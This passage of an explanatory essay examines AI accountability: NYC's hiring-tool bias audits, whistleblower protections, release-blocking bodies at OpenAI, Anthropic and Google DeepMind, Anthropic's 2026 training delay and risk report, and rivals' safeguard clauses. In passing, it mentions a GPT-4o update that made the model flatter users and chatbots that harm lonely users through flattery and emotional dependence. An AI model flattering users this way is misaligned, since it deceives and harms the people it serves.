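New York City tried to make testing mandatory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). Auditors compare selection rates by sex and race, using essentially the same ratio as Upstart's monitor.

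Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these audits on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits, and only 13 employers had posted the notice to job applicants that the law requires. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decision-making, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls that discretion "unfettered" and cites a count of 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

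Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.80, the traditional warning threshold in hiring discrimination cases. The tools may all be fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to post them. A published ratio of 0.65 would give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit.

An employer that keeps quiet risks fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 a year for one tool in daily use. That might deter employers if the city reliably caught offenders, but the New York State Comptroller found in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that it did not. The city identified one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, probably because applicants rarely know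 that software has rejected them.

### Staff who can find a problem but not fix it

In the shop's table, testing the model and keeping it anyway gives the worst result under either rule. A company is likely to do this when the staff who measure harm have no power to fix it. Their reports accumulate while the model stays in use, and the general counsel can then truthfully warn that more research will increase the company's legal exposure.

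Interview studies suggest that many staff are in this position. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on ethics at technology companies. These workers struggled to get attention in organizations that focused on launches and numerical targets, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they depended on. Many had to persuade other teams one at a time, and took personal risks when they raised a problem. In *It's about Power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people in software engineering and similar jobs and interviewed 21. Some had refused work or quit over ethical concerns, but others felt unable to object because they needed the income or an employer's support for their visa.

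Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and a leading witness for the states suing Meta, gave similar testimony in August 2026. He said the company's culture had made it "practically impossible to deliver features" for users' wellbeing and safety, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Meta disputes that it neglected safety.

If the shop let the analyst block anything she proved misleading, each report would come with a fix, and her research would be much less dangerous to the company in court.

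### How the information gets out

An employee whose warnings are ignored can take them to a regulator. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI developers, which it defines as companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Staff responsible for managing critical safety risks may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and the developer may not punish them for it. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and inform officers and directors each quarter.

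SB 53 covers little of the misbehavior that companies profit from. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that harms lonely users one at a time would not qualify, and neither would the shop's discounts. California's general whistleblower law would protect the shop's analyst if she reasonably believed that the discounts were illegal. An employee who reports harmful but lawful flattery may have no protection.

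Whistleblowers expose serious misconduct and often suffer for it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases that someone other than the company's management brought to light. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. In health care, where whistleblowers can collect a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud, though health care may differ in other ways.

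There is less evidence that reporting reduces misconduct. Jaron Wilde, in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing* (2017), found that companies were less likely than similar companies to misreport their finances for at least two years after their employees made whistleblowing complaints to the government. The complaints may have brought in regulators or new managers, who could account for some of the improvement. Stubben and Welch found that companies with busier internal hotlines later faced fewer fines and lawsuits, but this may be because employees report more at companies that already treat complaints seriously.

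Companies can also give staff a financial reason to stay quiet. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances. The misreporting companies that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower. Technology companies pay much of their staff in shares for ordinary reasons, such as keeping engineers from leaving, but those shares could also discourage an employee from reporting a profitable model's misbehavior.

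## Release decisions at AI laboratories

Most employees who find a problem with a model can only report it. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, written policies give a few people the authority to hold a model back. The companies created this authority mainly to prevent catastrophes, such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon, and it largely excludes everyday harms such as flattery and emotional dependence.

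### Who can hold back a model

OpenAI made its firmest commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who in return agreed not to object when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Directors of such a corporation must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. Under these commitments, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, can also demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model has met the company's own risk thresholds.

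The chair of OpenAI's safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. The committee's other three members sat on both boards when the agreement took effect, so they answered for the company's business as well as its safety. The committee does not approve ordinary launches. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or a delegate decides on those after advice from an internal safety group, and the board can reverse the decision.

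Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company. He knows the models far better than most compliance officers could, but he may have to slow down a business he helped build.

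Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent, because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They elect and can remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust has a direct say over a release only when Anthropic justifies the release by citing risks that other developers already pose, in which case both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report.

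The founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Outside investors can do little if the Trust's rules are broken. Sharma found that investors must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before they can sue to enforce the trust agreement, and must keep that stake throughout the case.

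Google DeepMind belongs to Google and has no comparable outside body. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, an internal governance group must accept the safety case before the general release of any model that reaches a dangerous level of capability. An earlier version named several such groups, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, both led by company executives.

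| Body | Who appoints it | What it may block | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Any release, on safety or security grounds | The Foundation's board, by changing its members |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic, from its own staff | A release with an inadequate risk assessment, deciding jointly with the chief executive | The board |
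| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees choose new ones | A release justified by rivals' risks; otherwise it acts by replacing directors | Founders and employees together |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Company management | A release with an inadequate safety case | Presumably Google's senior executives |

Formal powers over a laboratory can have little effect in practice. OpenAI's board had the undisputed right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, though not over a particular release. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat from staff if they replaced directors to stop a popular launch.

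### Whether anyone has used these powers

None of the four bodies is publicly known to have stopped a profitable release against the chief executive's wishes. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could request delays until a model had the right safeguards, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee is not known to have intervened over the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

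In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it would delay a new voice feature for paying customers by about a month, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of another model for more safety tests, and it came out in August. The voice feature could have brought in subscribers, but the second model was free to download, so delaying it cost little revenue. OpenAI did not credit the committee with either decision. Companies also miss launch dates for ordinary reasons, and they have an incentive to cite safety rather than admit that a product is unfinished.

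In Google's clearest case, the company stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people in February 2024, after the feature had launched and users had posted historically inaccurate images such as Black soldiers in Nazi uniform. Users could see that the feature was gone, but the public record does not show whether a safety council made the decision or an executive did so out of embarrassment.

### OpenAI's plan for erotica

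The best-documented dispute over a potentially profitable release concerns sexual content in ChatGPT. In an August 2025 interview, Altman cited the lack of a sexualized avatar as an example of OpenAI giving up growth for the good of its users. On October 14, he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults in December. Elon Musk's xAI already offered a flirtatious animated companion.

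OpenAI did not launch in December and moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. According to The Wall Street Journal, the outside experts OpenAI had appointed to advise it on users' wellbeing objected unanimously in January, citing worries about emotional dependence and children getting access. OpenAI planned to keep children out with a model that estimates a user's age, but at one point the model misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

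Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, had also opposed the plan because she doubted that the company could keep adult material away from teenagers. The Journal reported in February that OpenAI had dismissed her the month before. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure had nothing to do with the concerns she raised. She called the accusation false. An outsider cannot tell who is right, but other employees who disliked the plan would have noticed that one of its most senior critics was gone.

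In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the feature again to work on other priorities. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely after concerns from staff and investors. OpenAI did not rule out releasing the feature eventually.

The objections probably contributed to this decision, but it is hard to know how much. The advisers had no veto, and OpenAI kept working on the feature after they had all opposed it. By March the company was also dropping side projects to concentrate on its main products, which made erotica easier to give up. None of these reports credits the Safety and Security Committee with the decision. The Preparedness Framework would not have required a review of erotica, because it covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The committee's authority over "safety" is broad enough to include a chatbot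 that harms children, but the committee would have to take up the matter on its own or be asked to.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had held back its own work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that AI companies must slow down enough to develop the technology safely, though he opposed a general pause. He announced three decisions:

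- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

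In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reported that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied by January, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

Of the three, the release pause comes closest to giving up revenue. Anthropic began losing sales at once if a finished model was waiting; otherwise, the pause has cost nothing yet. The pretraining delay affects sales only later. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. Anthropic can keep selling its existing models, so it loses only the revenue the next one would have added. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost roughly $800 million, plus the revenue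 from any customers who left for a rival in the meantime.

Sharma recommends that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, so that a pause does not set off a financial crisis. Anthropic can afford a delay of that length. Mowshowitz put the company's funds at $131 billion in October, and it raised another $81 billion by selling shares on November 19. But it has also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, which it can pay for only if revenue keeps growing fast, so a long pause would be much harder to sustain than a short one.

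Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or that it would help its reputation with regulators and corporate customers.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the delay's effect on safety by modeling how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Its model gave a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Most progress continues during the six weeks because Anthropic's researchers keep working. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. He expected the 14-day wait to do more. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over more of the research, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two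 weeks and the full automation of nearly all office work by about four.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both men can be right because Amodei was describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its rivals, while Lifland was describing how much extra time it gives everyone else. The estimate also leaves out the delay's stated purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the model much harder to steal, the delay may be valuable even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

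Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have started training in November. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a pretense like that. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could also check Anthropic's claim, if they have access to the training schedule and permission to publish what they find.

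It is also unclear who made the decision. Amodei wrote that "we" had decided, without crediting the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust. The episode shows that the chief executive was willing to accept a delay, but not that a safety officer imposed one on him. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's filing that Anthropic would not slow down by itself, so it went further than he expected.

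### A company grading itself

Anthropic's officers can act on a risk only if the company assesses it accurately. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up its own research. This matters because AI that improves AI could leave less time to prepare for every other danger.

Under Anthropic's policy, AI research crosses a threshold when the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

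The public report said progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it described a higher true figure as "plausible", according to Brinsa. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. In the policy's example, that rate would produce a 76-fold yearly gain, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2.

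In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. The public wording was literally compatible with 1.97, but a reader would have thought the company was some way below the threshold.

Anthropic's caution about the number was partly reasonable, because the speedup is very hard to measure. When METR examined the company's progress up to October, most of its team estimated about twice the earlier pace but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Anthropic also believed that its own estimate was more likely too high than too low. Its mistake was to publish the conclusion without saying how uncertain it was, because a company that does this near a threshold will always seem to be on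 the safe side of it.

Anthropic made the correction about three months later, in an amended securities filing on November 10. It said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had already argued from METR's findings that the company had crossed it.

METR could correct the record only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic decided what the public could see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but a company that wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. Readers have to trust METR, which at least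 controlled its own conclusions and could reveal where the redactions mattered.

### What happens when a rival goes first

All three companies have allowed for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of its framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures.

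Anthropic's earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy to separate what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide list alone, but it does promise to follow it when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. Competitors' behavior can therefore lead Anthropic to tighten its safeguards as well as loosen them.

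The argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little. If a rival already sells a model that can help plan a cyberattack, an attacker refused by Anthropic can use the rival's model. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave the hypothetical example that if AI has an 80% chance of turning out well with a careful company in the lead and 60% with a careless one, the careful company should not drop out. That holds only if its presence does not make everyone else hurry, and Amodei has acknowledged that being ahead also speeds up the field.

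A clause might even discourage the first company from cutting corners, since any advantage will be brief if its rivals follow.

The argument is much weaker for misbehavior that companies profit from every day. A second unsafe model adds little danger because an attacker needs only one, but a second chatbot that flatters lonely people harms more people because each chatbot harms its own users. Likewise, the shop's buyers still lose $15 each if its competitor also advertises fake discounts. Delaware law makes no exception for directors whose rivals are also breaking the law.

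Even for catastrophic risks, a company may misjudge its rivals. Suppose three laboratories have such clauses, and each has a 5% chance every quarter of wrongly concluding that a competitor has dropped its safeguards. Over two years there are 24 chances for a mistake, and the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 71%

Once one company has relaxed its safeguards by mistake, the others have a real reason to follow. If careful checking cut the quarterly chance of such a mistake to 1%, the overall probability would fall to 21%. OpenAI's promise to confirm the change first is therefore valuable, provided the people who confirm it do not also want to launch.

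Anthropic's requirement that the board and the Trust approve is a better safeguard, because the trustees gain nothing from a launch. But someone at the company must first decide that the rule applies. Sharma says it covers decisions that rely "heavily" on comparisons with rivals, while *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version by the research group GovAI, says it covers decisions "partly" based on them. An executive in a hurry would prefer Sharma's narrower reading and could try to justify the launch on other grounds.

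A law that bound every developer would remove most of the excuse for releasing a risky model. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and training that pose an unacceptable risk, and Lifland agrees. They disagree about how much an American law would achieve. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland believes that making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries.
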